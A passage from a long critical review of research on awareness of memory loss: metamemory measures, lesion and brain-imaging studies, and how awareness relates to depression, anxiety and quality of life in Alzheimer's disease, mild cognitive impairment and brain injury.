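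Ben ranked the questions in the same order, so he has the same gamma, but he expected to recognise 90% of the answers and recognised 60%. Clara's average estimate was exactly right, but she had five of the six pairs the wrong way round. In *What are the neural correlates of meta-cognition and anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease?*, Hallam, Chan and colleagues (2020) call the ability to tell items apart *resolution*, and the match between a person's overall confidence and actual score *calibration*. Anna has both, Ben has only resolution and Clara has only calibration.

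A patient who does not know that his memory is poor might resemble Ben, who can tell which answers he is more likely to recognise but expects to recognise far more of them than he does. A researcher who looked only at gamma would find nothing wrong. Gamma is also unstable with so few questions, and swapping the order of a single pair would have raised Anna's score from 0.67 to 1. If a patient is certain that he will recognise every answer, gamma cannot be calculated, because all his ratings are the same.

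When people predict only yes or no, researchers can use the Hamann coefficient, which is the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total. Good recognition raises the score, as does good judgement. Someone who says yes to all ten items and recognises eight of them scores (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6 without distinguishing between them.

### Amnesia with and without poor judgement

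In *Memory and metamemory* (1986), Arthur Shimamura and Larry Squire tested whether people who lose their memory also lose the ability to judge it. They compared patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, patients having electroconvulsive therapy (a treatment for severe depression that can cause temporary amnesia), four people with amnesia from other causes, and control subjects.

In the first experiment, the patients and controls tried to answer general-knowledge questions. They then ranked the questions they had failed by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer, and took a recognition test on them. The patients with Korsakoff's syndrome made less accurate predictions than the controls, but the other amnesic patients were as accurate as the controls.

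General knowledge is a fairly easy test, because people with amnesia mostly learned it before they became ill. The second experiment therefore used sentences that the participants had just learned, and the results were the same. Shimamura and Squire concluded that poor metamemory is not a necessary part of amnesia, and that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome must have an additional impairment.

This is good evidence that people can lose their memory without losing the ability to judge it item by item. It is weaker evidence about whether they know their memory is bad, because the participants only ranked the questions. A ranking measures resolution, and a patient could rank every question correctly and still expect, like Ben, to recognise nearly all the answers. With only four people in the mixed group, the study could also have missed a mild impairment.

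The additional impairment in Korsakoff's syndrome probably comes from the frontal lobes. Schacter (1987), in *Memory, amnesia, and frontal lobe dysfunction*, reviews an experiment in which Squire gave patients two lists of sentences and later asked which list each sentence came from. He tested the healthy participants after a longer delay, so that they recognised no more sentences than the patients with Korsakoff's syndrome did. The Korsakoff patients were still much worse at identifying the list. N.A. and patients having electroconvulsive therapy did not have this extra difficulty. The Korsakoff patients also did worse than these other patients on tests sensitive to frontal-lobe damage, and the lower their scores, the worse they were at identifying the list. Their scores on these tests were unrelated to how many sentences they recognised.

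Schacter and colleagues found something similar in people with amnesia from various other causes, most of whom did badly on frontal tests. One of two people told the participants each made-up fact, such as that Bob Hope refuses to eat chicken. When participants later gave the right answer, nearly 40% of the time they did not remember that either person had told them.

Poor memory for when and where things happened could by itself affect awareness of memory loss. To realise that their memory has become worse, a person has to know when their failures happened. Korsakoff's patient, who admitted his memory was poor but said it always had been, may have been unable to do this. This is speculative, since neither experiment measured what the patients believed about their memory.

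In 1989, Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire tested whether frontal damage alone impairs people's judgement of their own memory by studying patients with frontal-lobe lesions but no general amnesia. When these patients had learned sentences one to three days earlier, their feeling-of-knowing predictions were less accurate than those of healthy people. Their predictions were not impaired soon after learning or for general knowledge. Frontal damage therefore seems to matter most when the memory is weak and the person has to judge what they know from a few fragments.

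In 2004, Schnyer and colleagues narrowed down the location by studying patients with frontal lesions. Among those who made the least accurate feeling-of-knowing predictions, the damage overlapped in the right medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The patients' confidence in answers they had already given was about as accurate as healthy people's, so one kind of metamemory judgement can fail while another remains intact. However, the patients also remembered less than the healthy participants, so they are a less clear example of impaired judgement with intact memory.

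Together, the lesion studies show that amnesia and poor judgement of one's memory can each occur largely without the other. This helps explain how the patients described by Rose and Symonds could be severely amnesic yet well aware of it.

### Brain scans of people who are unaware

In most studies of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, researchers instead measure how aware each patient is of their memory loss, scan the patients' brains, and look for regions where the less aware patients have less tissue or less activity. They often measure activity with a PET scan that tracks a radioactive form of glucose. Regions that take up less of it are using less energy and are probably less active.

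In *Anosognosia for memory deficits in mild cognitive impairment* (2017), Vannini, Hanseeuw and colleagues scanned 31 people whose mild cognitive impairment affected their memory. The participants answered 18 questions about how often they forgot things in everyday life, and recalled a short story after 20 minutes. The researchers put both scores on a common scale, using 251 cognitively normal older people as the reference, and took the difference. People who recalled little but reported few problems counted as unaware.

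The less aware people had lower glucose metabolism in two areas. One was towards the back of the brain's inner surface, in the precuneus and neighbouring posterior cingulate cortex, which are active when people think about themselves and recall their own past. The other was in the right medial temporal lobe, including the hippocampus. Vannini and colleagues also measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together at rest. In the less aware people, the area at the back was less closely coupled with the orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes) and parts of the parietal lobes.

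The hippocampal result is hard to interpret because story recall makes up half of the awareness score. A person with a damaged hippocampus will recall less of the story, which moves their score towards "unaware" even if their answers about everyday forgetting stay the same. The patients also varied more in their recall than in their complaints, so recall had more influence on the score. Vannini and colleagues adjusted for age but not for memory, so some of the apparent link between the hippocampus and awareness may be the known link between the hippocampus and memory.

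Guerrier, Le Men and colleagues (2018), in *Involvement of the Cingulate Cortex in Anosognosia*, avoided this problem by using caregivers' answers instead of a memory test. They compared how 30 people with early Alzheimer's disease and their caregivers answered 35 questions about everyday difficulties. The less aware patients had less grey matter and lower metabolism in the left dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the brain, towards the front. This region helps people detect their own errors, so damage to it might stop the comparator in Agnew and Morris's model from registering a mismatch.

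Two kinds of scan pointed to the same region, which is encouraging, but both results depend on the same questionnaire from the same small group, so a few unusually pessimistic caregivers could have distorted both. Guerrier and colleagues found no relation between awareness and any of their memory or executive tests. This might suggest that unawareness is separate from other cognitive problems, but with 30 patients and a correction for testing many relations at once, the study could have detected only a strong relation.

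Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Correlates of Anosognosia in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment*, asked whether the brain region linked to poor awareness depends on how awareness is measured. They studied 15 people with mild cognitive impairment and 12 with Alzheimer's disease, using a clinician's rating, a questionnaire for patient and caregiver, and the patient's own judgement of their performance on five cognitive tests. With all three methods, less aware patients had less grey matter in the medial temporal lobes, particularly around the right hippocampus. The researchers interpret this as support for a single mechanism based on failing memory.

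The evidence for a single mechanism is weaker than that suggests. The hippocampal result for the caregiver questionnaire and the result for one of the five self-ratings held up after the researchers corrected for comparing thousands of points in each brain. The other results appeared only without the correction, so some could be due to chance. The self-ratings also have the same flaw as Vannini's score, because patients who did worse on a test tended to have a larger gap between their rating and their result. The questionnaire result is the most convincing because its scores had no significant relation to performance on the memory tests.

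Larger samples have given more support to the posterior cingulate cortex's role in awareness. In *Multimodal neural correlates of cognitive awareness in aging and Alzheimer's disease*, Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2025) compared 785 people's ratings of their everyday abilities with those of informants. The participants ranged from cognitively normal to demented. Among people with mild cognitive impairment and people with Alzheimer's dementia, those with lower metabolism in the left posterior cingulate were less aware. In a study of 23 people with Alzheimer's disease, *Anosognosia in Alzheimer disease* (2015), Perrotin and colleagues had already found low metabolism in the posterior cingulate and orbitofrontal cortex of less aware patients. They measured awareness against a memory test rather than an informant's ratings, so the posterior cingulate result doesn't seem to depend on one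 method.

### Why the regions differ

Hallam and colleagues reviewed 32 imaging studies of Alzheimer's disease and found eight regions that were repeatedly associated with unawareness or poor metamemory. The most frequent were the inferior frontal gyrus (on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe), the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial temporal lobe. The other five were three further frontal areas, the posterior cingulate cortex and the insula, which lies folded beneath the outer surface of the brain. Together these regions cover a large part of the brain, but of the nine studies that related an anosognosia score to brain structure, five reported no significant region.

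Some of the disagreement comes from where researchers looked. Eight of the 14 structural studies in the review examined only regions chosen beforehand. A study that measures only the frontal lobes can only find a frontal result, and later researchers who choose their regions from earlier findings will tend to confirm them. Tondelli and colleagues cite a review by Zamboni and Wilcock in which studies of patients' judgements of their own performance mostly implicated frontal regions, while studies that used informants more often implicated temporal and parietal ones. The two methods may measure different abilities, but some of the older studies had concentrated on the frontal lobes from the start.

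Researchers' adjustments also change the results. *Anosognosia in Dementia*, a 2022 study of blood flow in people with several types of dementia, initially linked unawareness to frontal and temporal areas and to the anterior cingulate on both sides. After the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education and general cognitive ability, only regions on the right were still linked to the overall awareness score. Guerrier's result was on the left. Because the side can depend on the adjustments or on a sample of 30, it would be unwise to base a theory on it.

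The stage of the disease probably also matters. In Cacciamani's analysis, declining awareness was associated with amyloid in 80 of 86 cortical regions among people with mild cognitive impairment, but in none among people with dementia. By the dementia stage, amyloid may have built up so much in all patients that it no longer distinguishes those who are aware from those who are not. The hippocampus could be hard to link to unawareness in dementia for the same reason. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* (2021), a review, cites two studies that found a relation between unawareness and the medial temporal lobe and one that found none.

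Even with perfect methods, studies might not have found a single region responsible for unawareness. If unawareness can come from a failure at any step of Agnew and Morris's model, then damage in different places could have the same result. A group of patients will have a mixture of these failures, and a scan averaged over the group will show whichever is most common. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the multiple-cause theory hard to refute, since almost any set of regions would fit it. Researchers could test the theory better by sorting patients by how their awareness fails, for instance by whether it fades after a delay, and then comparing their brains.

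### Stimulating the posterior cingulate

A scan can show that patients who are unaware of their memory loss have low activity in the posterior cingulate, but not that the low activity makes them unaware. Alzheimer's disease damages many regions at once, and the posterior cingulate is among the first affected. Researchers could test for a causal role by briefly disturbing the region in healthy people and checking whether they become worse at judging their own memory.

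In *Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS*, Bellaali, Sulcova and colleagues (2026) used magnetic pulses through the scalp to dampen activity in the right posterior cingulate of 12 healthy adults aged 26 to 30. An ordinary stimulation coil can't reach this region, so they used one designed to reach deeper and delivered 600 pulses in 40 seconds. Each person also had a sham session a week earlier or later, with the coil turned so that it made the same clicks but had little effect on the brain. Brain scans began about 15 minutes after each session.

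Activity in the posterior cingulate was less closely coupled with eight other areas after the real stimulation than after the sham. Six of these belong to the default mode network, a set of regions that are active when people's thoughts turn inward. Neither session included a scan before the stimulation, so some of the difference could reflect ordinary variation from week to week, although the difference did not depend on which session came first.

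Bellaali and colleagues did not measure awareness, memory or any other behaviour, and they acknowledge that their results cannot show an effect on any of these. Their experiment does show that researchers can probably use stimulation to disturb this network for long enough to give people a short test. The proposed next step is to ask people for confidence ratings during that time and see whether the ratings become less accurate while performance on the task stays the same. Even a clear result would not establish whether less accurate ratings of single answers have much to do with a patient insisting for years that his memory is fine.

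### Do the tests match awareness in daily life?

Brandt, de Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Metamemory monitoring in Alzheimer's disease*, reviewed 21 studies and concluded that people with the disease judge their memory fairly accurately just after using it, but tend to overestimate it when they have to predict how well they will remember. Moulin and colleagues, for example, asked 16 patients and 16 healthy people to choose which of two words they had seen before and to say how confident they were. The patients chose the right word less often and were less confident overall, but their confidence matched their accuracy as closely as the healthy group's did.

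Other results in the review are less favourable. In a test of memory for smells, 143 patients were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the same was true of 143 healthy people. Studies of feeling-of-knowing mostly found that patients overestimated what they would recognise. Patients may do better with confidence ratings because they have an answer to examine, whereas predicting whether they will recognise a forgotten word depends on fragments of memory they may not have.

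Bastin and colleagues compared both kinds of awareness directly in their 44 patients with mild cognitive impairment. On the word pairs, the 23 who later developed Alzheimer's disease had an average Hamann coefficient of 0.03, which is no better than chance, while the healthy participants averaged 0.29. The healthy participants recognised 74% of the words they had said they would recognise and about 66% of those they had said they would not, compared with 52% and 49% for the future Alzheimer's patients. Both groups' predictions barely distinguished between the two sets of words, so much of the difference in the coefficient seems to come from the healthy group's better recognition. With definitions of words, which test old knowledge, the patients' predictions were as accurate as anyone's.

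The same patients and a relative of each also rated the patient's memory in 13 everyday situations. By this measure, 18 of the 23 future Alzheimer's patients were unaware of their memory problems. Their everyday awareness was not significantly related to their predictions about the word pairs, and the 18 unaware patients predicted no less accurately than the five aware ones. A comparison with only five people in one group can easily miss a real difference, but this one does rule out a very close correspondence between the two measures.

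Two other comparisons gave similar results. Tondelli and colleagues describe a study by Hannesdottir and Morris of 92 people with Alzheimer's disease, in which clinicians' ratings agreed with the gap between patients' and informants' reports, but neither agreed with how well patients judged their own test performance. In Tondelli's own sample, the clinician's rating and the questionnaire correlated at 0.61. The questionnaire's correlations with patients' judgments of their performance on memory tests ranged from 0.20 to 0.42, and none was statistically significant.

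The main evidence for a connection comes from a 2016 study by Cosentino and colleagues, which Brandt and colleagues include in their review. Cosentino and colleagues gave a feeling-of-knowing test to 49 people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Clinical ratings had classed 22 of them as aware of their memory loss and 27 as unaware. The two groups gave similar ratings to the items they went on to get right, but the unaware patients gave higher ratings to the items they got wrong. We would expect this pattern if everyday unawareness grew out of many unnoticed mistakes, because a person who feels much the same about wrong answers as about right ones has little reason to doubt their memory.

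These findings are compatible if the two abilities are related but people can have one without the other. N.A. was well aware of his memory loss in general but, by his own account, was poor at predicting single failures. Shimamura and Squire's results suggest the opposite is also possible, because a patient who ranks unanswered questions correctly could still believe he is fit to return to his old job.

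A patient's general belief about their memory is likely to matter more for distress than their judgments about single test items. Many more people would despair at realising that they can no longer work or live alone than at misjudging whether they would recognise a word from a list. Normal scores on a feeling-of-knowing test are therefore not enough to class a patient as aware in a study of whether awareness makes people depressed.

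## Awareness, depression and anxiety in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment

Most evidence on whether people who know about their memory loss are more distressed comes from patients with Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment. They far outnumber people with lasting amnesia, so researchers can compare groups instead of relying on single cases such as A.B.'s. These comparisons test the weaker form of the claim that knowing is sufficient for distress. They are only a rough guide to amnesia, because patients with Alzheimer's disease who know they are forgetful may also know that their disease will get worse.

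### Counting the studies

A 2025 review by Gallingani and colleagues found 46 studies of how anosognosia relates to psychiatric symptoms in dementia, 28 of which looked at depression in Alzheimer's disease. In most of these 28, people who were more aware of their deficits had more symptoms of depression. Seven found no relation, and the review lists three that found the reverse.

One of those three, the study of 12 people by Clare and colleagues, seems to be in the wrong group. The less aware patients reported less depression, but their caregivers were more depressed. Another of the three is a Brazilian study of 89 people by Lacerda and colleagues. Azocar, Livingston and Huntley (2021), in *The Association Between Impaired Awareness and Depression, Anxiety, and Apathy*, count it as a study in which *more* aware people were more depressed. The two reviews also disagree about a Japanese study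 of 42 people by Nakaaki and colleagues, which Azocar and colleagues count as a reverse result and Gallingani and colleagues do not. Some scales give high scores for good awareness and others for poor awareness, so the direction of a result is easy to misread.

Azocar and colleagues reviewed only studies of mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Of the 23 that measured depression, 13 found more of it in people who were more aware, eight found no relation and two found less. Using a standard checklist, they rated 13 of the 23 studies as high quality and ten as moderate. Greater awareness went with more depression in ten of the high-quality studies but only three of the moderate-quality ones. This is some reassurance that poor methods aren't producing the relation, because if they were, we would expect to see it more often in the weaker studies.

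Neither review combined the results into a single estimate, and a count of studies is a poor substitute. A count gives a study of 12 people the same weight as a study of 321, and it does not show how strong the relation is. It also depends on which results reached statistical significance, so two almost identical results can be counted differently. Kashiwa and colleagues found a significant correlation of −0.29 between unawareness and depression in 84 people, which counts in favour of the relation. Lehrner and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 in 43 people, which counts as finding no relation because it was not significant.

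Azocar and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis because the studies were too different. Researchers had used sixteen methods to measure awareness and ten to measure depression. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* includes a meta-analysis of how awareness differs between stages of the disease. No meta-analysis seems to have pooled results on the relation between awareness and mood, so nobody has a good estimate of its average strength.

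### How strong the relation is

Correlations from individual studies give a rough idea of how closely awareness and depression are related. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in depression scores that goes along with differences in awareness. The table shows the results from Kashiwa's and Clare's studies, three others that Azocar and colleagues reviewed (by Smith, Conde-Sala and Vogel, each with colleagues), and *What contributes to a good quality of life in early dementia?* by Woods, Nelis and colleagues (2014). A negative correlation means that less aware people were less depressed.

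| Study | People | Correlation between unawareness and depression | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare and colleagues | 12 | −0.70 | 49% |
| Smith and colleagues | 23 | −0.58 | 34% |
| Kashiwa and colleagues | 84 | −0.29 | 9% |
| Woods and colleagues | 101 | −0.41 | 17% |
| Conde-Sala and colleagues | 141 | −0.46 in mild disease, −0.36 in moderate | 21% and 13% |
| Vogel and colleagues | 321 | 0.07 | under 1% |

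The strongest correlations come from the smallest studies. With only 12 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so small studies that report a significant relation tend to exaggerate it. Small studies that found nothing may also have gone unpublished, and Azocar and colleagues did not search for unpublished work. The larger studies suggest that awareness accounts for between almost none and about a fifth of the variation in depression. Vogel's result is the hardest to dismiss, because a sample of 321 people is large enough to detect even a weak relation.

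The study by Woods and colleagues is particularly informative because it measured awareness in several ways in the same people. They recruited 101 people with early dementia, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, from memory clinics in North Wales. They compared each patient's ratings of their own memory and ability to do everyday tasks, such as running a home, with a carer's ratings. Patients who were less aware of their memory problems tended to be less depressed (r = −0.41). The correlation was weaker for unawareness of difficulty with everyday tasks (r = −0.24), which explained about 6% of the variation in depression. Each measure alone left over 80% of the variation unexplained. Woods and colleagues excluded anyone with major depression, which may have made both correlations weaker than they would be among patients in general.

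### The IDEAL cohort

The largest single comparison comes from IDEAL, a British study of people living at home with mild to moderate dementia. In *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?*, Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 917 participants, 55% of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

An interviewer first asked each person nine questions about difficulties typical of dementia. The 83 people who acknowledged none of them formed the low-awareness group. Everyone else answered more detailed questions, and 103 people qualified for the high-awareness group by meeting four conditions:

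- They used a diagnostic label such as "dementia" for their condition.
- They could give the diagnosis their doctor had made.
- They put it down to changes in the brain or a physical illness.
- They expected it to get worse.

These conditions come closer to insight than to awareness of memory loss alone.

On a ten-item depression questionnaire, 8.4% of the low-awareness group and 38.8% of the high-awareness group scored above the cut-off for depressed mood. After adjusting for age, sex and type of dementia, Alexander and colleagues estimated that the odds of depressed mood were 4.5 times as high in the high-awareness group. The estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 11.9) because only seven people in the low-awareness group scored above the cut-off.

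Subtracting the high-awareness group from the totals leaves 731 people who acknowledged some difficulty but did not meet all four conditions, and about 30% of them had depressed mood. Most of the difference in depressed mood is therefore between people who acknowledged no difficulty and those who acknowledged some. The further increase was much smaller, from 30% to 39%, among people who could also name the disease and expected it to get worse.

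In the high-awareness group, 61 of the 103 people scored below the cut-off for depression, although they knew they had dementia and expected it to get worse. This counts against the strict form of the claim that knowing is sufficient for distress, at least for depression. Some of the 61 may still have been upset about their condition, because a person can grieve over a diagnosis without reaching the cut-off on a general depression questionnaire.

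The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the high-awareness group was also younger and scored higher on neuroticism, a lasting tendency towards worry and low mood. Alexander and colleagues measured personality only after the diagnosis, so they could not tell whether the difference in neuroticism existed before the diagnosis. Second, they relied on patients' own answers to measure both awareness and mood. Someone who says no to nine questions about everyday difficulties, whether from unawareness, pride or a wish to end the interview, may also say no when asked whether they feel sad.

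### Younger patients and earlier stages

If awareness of an illness causes distress, it should cause more when the illness takes more away. People who develop Alzheimer's disease in their fifties or early sixties are more likely than older patients to have a job and a family that depends on them. In *Awareness and Its Association With Affective Symptoms* (2013), van Vliet and colleagues compared 142 people with young-onset Alzheimer's disease and 126 with late-onset disease, assessing them three times over a year. The odds of impaired awareness were more than twice as high in the late-onset group. In both groups, people with intact awareness had more depressive symptoms, and at the first assessment this association was stronger in the young-onset group.

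We would expect this if people become depressed over what they know they are losing, but van Vliet and colleagues did not measure what each person had lost. High awareness at the start did not predict new depressive symptoms during the year, which is relevant to whether awareness leads to depression or depression leads to awareness.

The evidence in mild cognitive impairment is more limited. Kelleher and colleagues studied 75 people, measuring insight by the difference between patients' and informants' answers to a short questionnaire about signs of dementia. Gallingani and colleagues summarize the results inconsistently. They write that people with preserved insight had more depression and anxiety than those without, but also that higher depression and anxiety predicted *lower* insight. In their discussion they rely only on the first finding, which may well be correct, but Kelleher's study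 can't be given much weight based on a contradictory summary.

In a much larger sample, Lehrner and colleagues took the difference between people's complaints about their memory and their scores on a memory test. Those who complained less than their scores warranted were less depressed. This held for the 137 people with mild cognitive impairment that affected memory, the 181 whose impairment affected other abilities, the 280 who complained of decline but scored normally, and even the 211 healthy controls.

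Healthy controls who complain about their memory have no memory loss to be aware of, so in that group the measure probably reflects how harshly people judge themselves. If it partly reflects self-criticism in patients too, some of the relation between "awareness" and depression in mild cognitive impairment has little to do with recognising a real loss.

### When relatives rate the mood

Relatives can also judge a patient's mood, so studies need not rely on patients' own reports. Fawzy, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in Alzheimer's disease dementia patients*, used this method with 112 people from a large North American database. The patient and a study partner, usually someone close to them, each rated the decline in the patient's memory from 1 to 4. Fawzy and colleagues classed a patient as aware if both average ratings were at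 least 2.5, and as having anosognosia if only the partner's average was. They kept only patients whose classification stayed largely the same over time, which left 59 aware and 53 unaware.

The study partners reported depression in 32% of the aware patients and 40% of the unaware ones. This difference was in the opposite direction to the one in IDEAL, but it was not statistically significant. Fawzy and colleagues then followed the patients who had no depression at the start, typically for about a year. The unaware patients developed depression at 1.23 times the rate of the aware ones, with a confidence interval from 0.45 to 3.34. The result is therefore compatible with unawareness halving the rate of new depression or tripling it.

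The database also excluded people with higher scores on a depression questionnaire. If awareness makes some people depressed, they are the most likely to have been excluded, and the remaining aware patients would seem less distressed than aware patients in general.

Using the partner's ratings for both awareness and mood creates another problem. A partner whose exhaustion makes the patient look unaware, like the wife in the invented example, may also make the patient look depressed, which could hide a real tendency for aware patients to be more depressed. Van Vliet's study partly avoids this problem because, although caregivers also rated the patients' mood, van Vliet and colleagues rated awareness with a separate guideline instead of subtracting one questionnaire from another. They found more depression in aware patients. The relation therefore does not depend on patients describing their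 own mood, which matters because patients may fail to recognise how they feel. *Awareness of Psychiatric Symptoms in a Mixed Clinical Sample of Older Adults* reports that, of 940 older clinic patients, 27.9% failed to recognise depression and 16.6% failed to recognise anxiety.

### Anxiety

People can be frightened of what memory loss will do to them without being low or hopeless, so anxiety is worth considering separately from depression. Far fewer researchers have measured anxiety than depression. Azocar and colleagues found only four studies of it in mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease, and in all four the less aware patients were less anxious.

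Two of the four studies give an idea of the size of the relation. Derouesné and colleagues found a correlation of −0.3 between unawareness and anxiety in 88 people, or about 9% of the variation, which was still present after an average of 21 months. They found no such relation with depression. Jacus studied 20 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 20 with mild cognitive impairment, and found a correlation of about 0.41 between awareness and anxiety, or 17% of the variation. In *Awareness, apathy, and depression in Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*, Jacus also reports that awareness did not correlate with cognitive test scores, so the more aware patients were not just the less impaired ones.

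In the third study, Clare and colleagues grouped 101 people by their pattern of awareness. Those with low awareness were less anxious than those with moderate awareness, but depression did not differ significantly between groups. In the fourth study, Horning and colleagues found that awareness predicted anxiety in 107 people, even after they adjusted for cognitive impairment.

The four-out-of-four result is less conclusive than it sounds because Azocar and colleagues did not include van Vliet's study, which was more than twice as large as any of the four. Van Vliet and colleagues found that aware patients had more depressive symptoms but not more anxiety. Fawzy and colleagues also found no significant relation between awareness and anxiety, which study partners reported in 17% of aware patients and 28% of unaware ones.

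Both studies relied on caregivers or study partners to report anxiety, and a relative may not notice worry that a patient keeps private. However, caregivers in van Vliet's study evidently did notice sadness, which makes this explanation less convincing. Aware patients are probably more anxious on average, but the evidence is weaker than for depression.

Clare's result also raises the possibility that anxiety is worst when people are only partly aware. Someone who keeps noticing that something is wrong, but does not know what it is or when it will happen next, has good reason to be anxious. N.A. described his memory in similar terms, although nobody recorded whether it made him anxious. To test the idea, researchers would need to compare people with low, partial and full awareness on the same anxiety scale, in a sample large enough to detect a peak at partial awareness.

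### Which deficits, and which kind of low mood

Depression seems to be more closely related to awareness of memory loss than to awareness of changes in behaviour. Starkstein and colleagues studied 170 people with Alzheimer's disease, using a questionnaire that scores awareness of cognitive and behavioural problems separately. Patients who were unaware of their cognitive problems were less depressed, while those unaware of their behavioural problems were no less depressed than others but had more symptoms of mania and more uncontrolled laughter. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found in 55 people that higher depression scores were associated with lower odds of being unaware of memory problems, but were not significantly related to awareness of behavioural symptoms.

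One possible reason is that memory failures interrupt patients' own plans all day, whereas relatives may suffer most from a patient's rudeness or restlessness. Alternatively, the brain damage that makes people behave inappropriately may also make them cheerful, whether or not they are aware of their behavior. Lacerda's study may be an exception. Azocar and colleagues interpret it as showing that patients who were more aware of their emotional state and social difficulties were also more depressed.

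The link between awareness and low mood may also depend on the kind of low mood. Migliorelli and colleagues distinguished major depression from dysthymia, a milder low mood that lasts for years, in 73 people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients with anosognosia had less dysthymia, but not less major depression. Gallingani and colleagues cite the suggestion that dysthymia is more often a reaction to cognitive decline, while major depression comes more directly from changes in the brain. Compatible with this, Troisi and colleagues found that the more aware of their 42 patients scored higher on psychological symptoms of depression, such as sadness and guilt, but not on physical symptoms, such as poor sleep.

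The suggestion is attractive but rests on small samples. Probably few of Migliorelli and colleagues' 73 patients had major depression, so the study could easily have missed a relation between it and awareness. The larger studies do little to resolve this, because Woods and colleagues excluded people with major depression, Fawzy's database excluded people with high depression scores, and Alexander and colleagues used a short questionnaire that cannot distinguish major depression from milder low mood. These studies mostly show that aware people have more mild or moderate symptoms, and they leave open whether awareness is closely related to the most severe depression.

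### Quality of life

Some researchers also ask patients to rate their quality of life. In IDEAL, the low-awareness group gave better ratings than the high-awareness group on all three measures. On a questionnaire about health, friends, money and similar matters, scored from 13 to 52, the low-awareness group averaged 41 and the high-awareness group averaged 35. On a well-being scale from 0 to 100, the averages were 71 and 56. The low-awareness group was also more satisfied with life. Alexander and colleagues consider differences of this size clinically meaningful. Caregivers of the two groups were about equally stressed.

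It is unclear whether awareness lowers quality of life by itself or only when it goes with depression. In IDEAL, the difference persisted after adjustment for depressed mood. Alexander and colleagues take this as a sign that aware people's low ratings reflect a judgment of their situation and not only depressive pessimism. But Woods and colleagues, using the same quality-of-life questionnaire, got a different result. Patients who were more aware of their memory problems rated their quality of life somewhat lower (unawareness and quality of life correlated at 0.21), and this relation disappeared once the analysis included depression scores. *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease* cites another study with the same result.

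A likely reason for the disagreement is that the researchers adjusted for mood differently. Alexander and colleagues only recorded whether each person was above or below a cut-off of 4 on the depression questionnaire. A person who scored 0 and a person who scored 3 both counted as "not depressed", although the second was probably less happy. Their adjustment would therefore have removed only part of the effect of mood. Woods and colleagues used the full range of scores, which should have removed more of it.

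The studies also assessed awareness of different things, but this explains less than it appears to. Woods and colleagues and Alexander and colleagues both assessed awareness of the condition itself. Woods and colleagues interviewed patients and carers separately and rated the transcripts, and these ratings had almost no relation to quality of life (a correlation of 0.06). IDEAL measured both awareness and quality of life from the patients' own answers. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that people who are reluctant to admit to symptoms may also want to present their lives as unchanged, but add that this way of coping may really help people to stay satisfied.

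In a Brazilian study reported in a conference abstract, *Awareness of disease and Quality of Life of People with Alzheimer's Disease*, Nogueira, Belfort and colleagues (2025) divided 179 patients into 32 with preserved awareness, 88 with mildly impaired awareness and 59 with little or none. Quality of life was lowest in the group with preserved awareness and highest in the least aware group, even though the least aware group also had the most severe depression, more cognitive impairment and more difficulty with everyday activities.

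The abstract gives no average scores. It also mentions no adjustment for the severity of dementia, so the extra depression may reflect more advanced disease. Nor does it specify whether patients or carers rated the patients' depression. If carers rated depression while patients rated their own quality of life, a patient who felt fine could have been recorded as both content and depressed.

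## Awareness and mood after brain injury and in lasting amnesia

In dementia, memory and awareness tend to decline together, so researchers can rarely observe how mood changes as awareness grows. This is easier to observe after a single brain injury, because over the following months a person may become more aware of their problems while their memory stays much the same. If knowing about the problems causes distress, the person should become more distressed as their awareness grows.

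Most of this research concerns traumatic brain injury, damage from a blow to the head, often in a road accident or a fall. Many people with such injuries have a poor memory, but few have amnesia in the strict sense, because the injury usually affects their attention, planning or self-control too. *Insight and executive functions in acquired brain injury* reports that 30–50% of people with moderate to severe injuries have impaired awareness. Awareness tends to improve during the first year, and people generally recognise changes in their thinking and behaviour sooner than emotional and social changes.

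### More aware and more distressed

*Impaired self-awareness after traumatic brain injury* (Dromer, Kheloufi and Azouvi, 2021) reviewed 12 studies that related awareness to emotional state. In 11 of them, patients who were more aware had more mood problems. The pattern is less consistent in Alzheimer's disease, where Azocar and colleagues found it for depression in 13 of 23 studies.

The idea that returning insight brings distress rests partly on a study by Godfrey and colleagues (1993), which Fleming, Winnington and colleagues (2006) review in *The Development of Self-Awareness and Relationship to Emotional Functioning*. Godfrey and colleagues compared three groups of people with closed head injuries, in which nothing pierces the skull. They saw 24 people six months after the injury, 19 after a year and 23 after two to three years. The six-month group understated their behavioural problems,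 while the two later groups were more aware of theirs and more distressed.

Godfrey and colleagues studied different people at each stage, so they did not observe anyone becoming more aware. The later groups had also had more time to fail at their old jobs, lose a partner or give up hope of a full recovery. Any of these could make a person miserable, however accurately they judged their own behaviour.

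In *Cluster analysis of self-awareness levels in adults with traumatic brain injury* (1998), Fleming, Strong and Ashton gave 55 adults with severe injuries several questionnaires and interviews, then statistically grouped people with similar scores. This produced three groups: 23 people with high awareness, 23 with low awareness and eight who had recovered well. The high-awareness group was more depressed and anxious than the low-awareness group, and also more motivated to change.

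The researchers used depression and anxiety scores to help form the groups, so the method itself was likely to produce a difference in mood. The difference suggests that awareness and distress often occurred in the same people, but it is a poor guide to how closely the two are related. The researchers did not use the outcome measures to form the groups, so comparing outcomes avoids this problem. The two groups did not differ significantly in disability or in how far they had returned to ordinary life, so there is no sign that the aware patients were more distressed because they had done worse.

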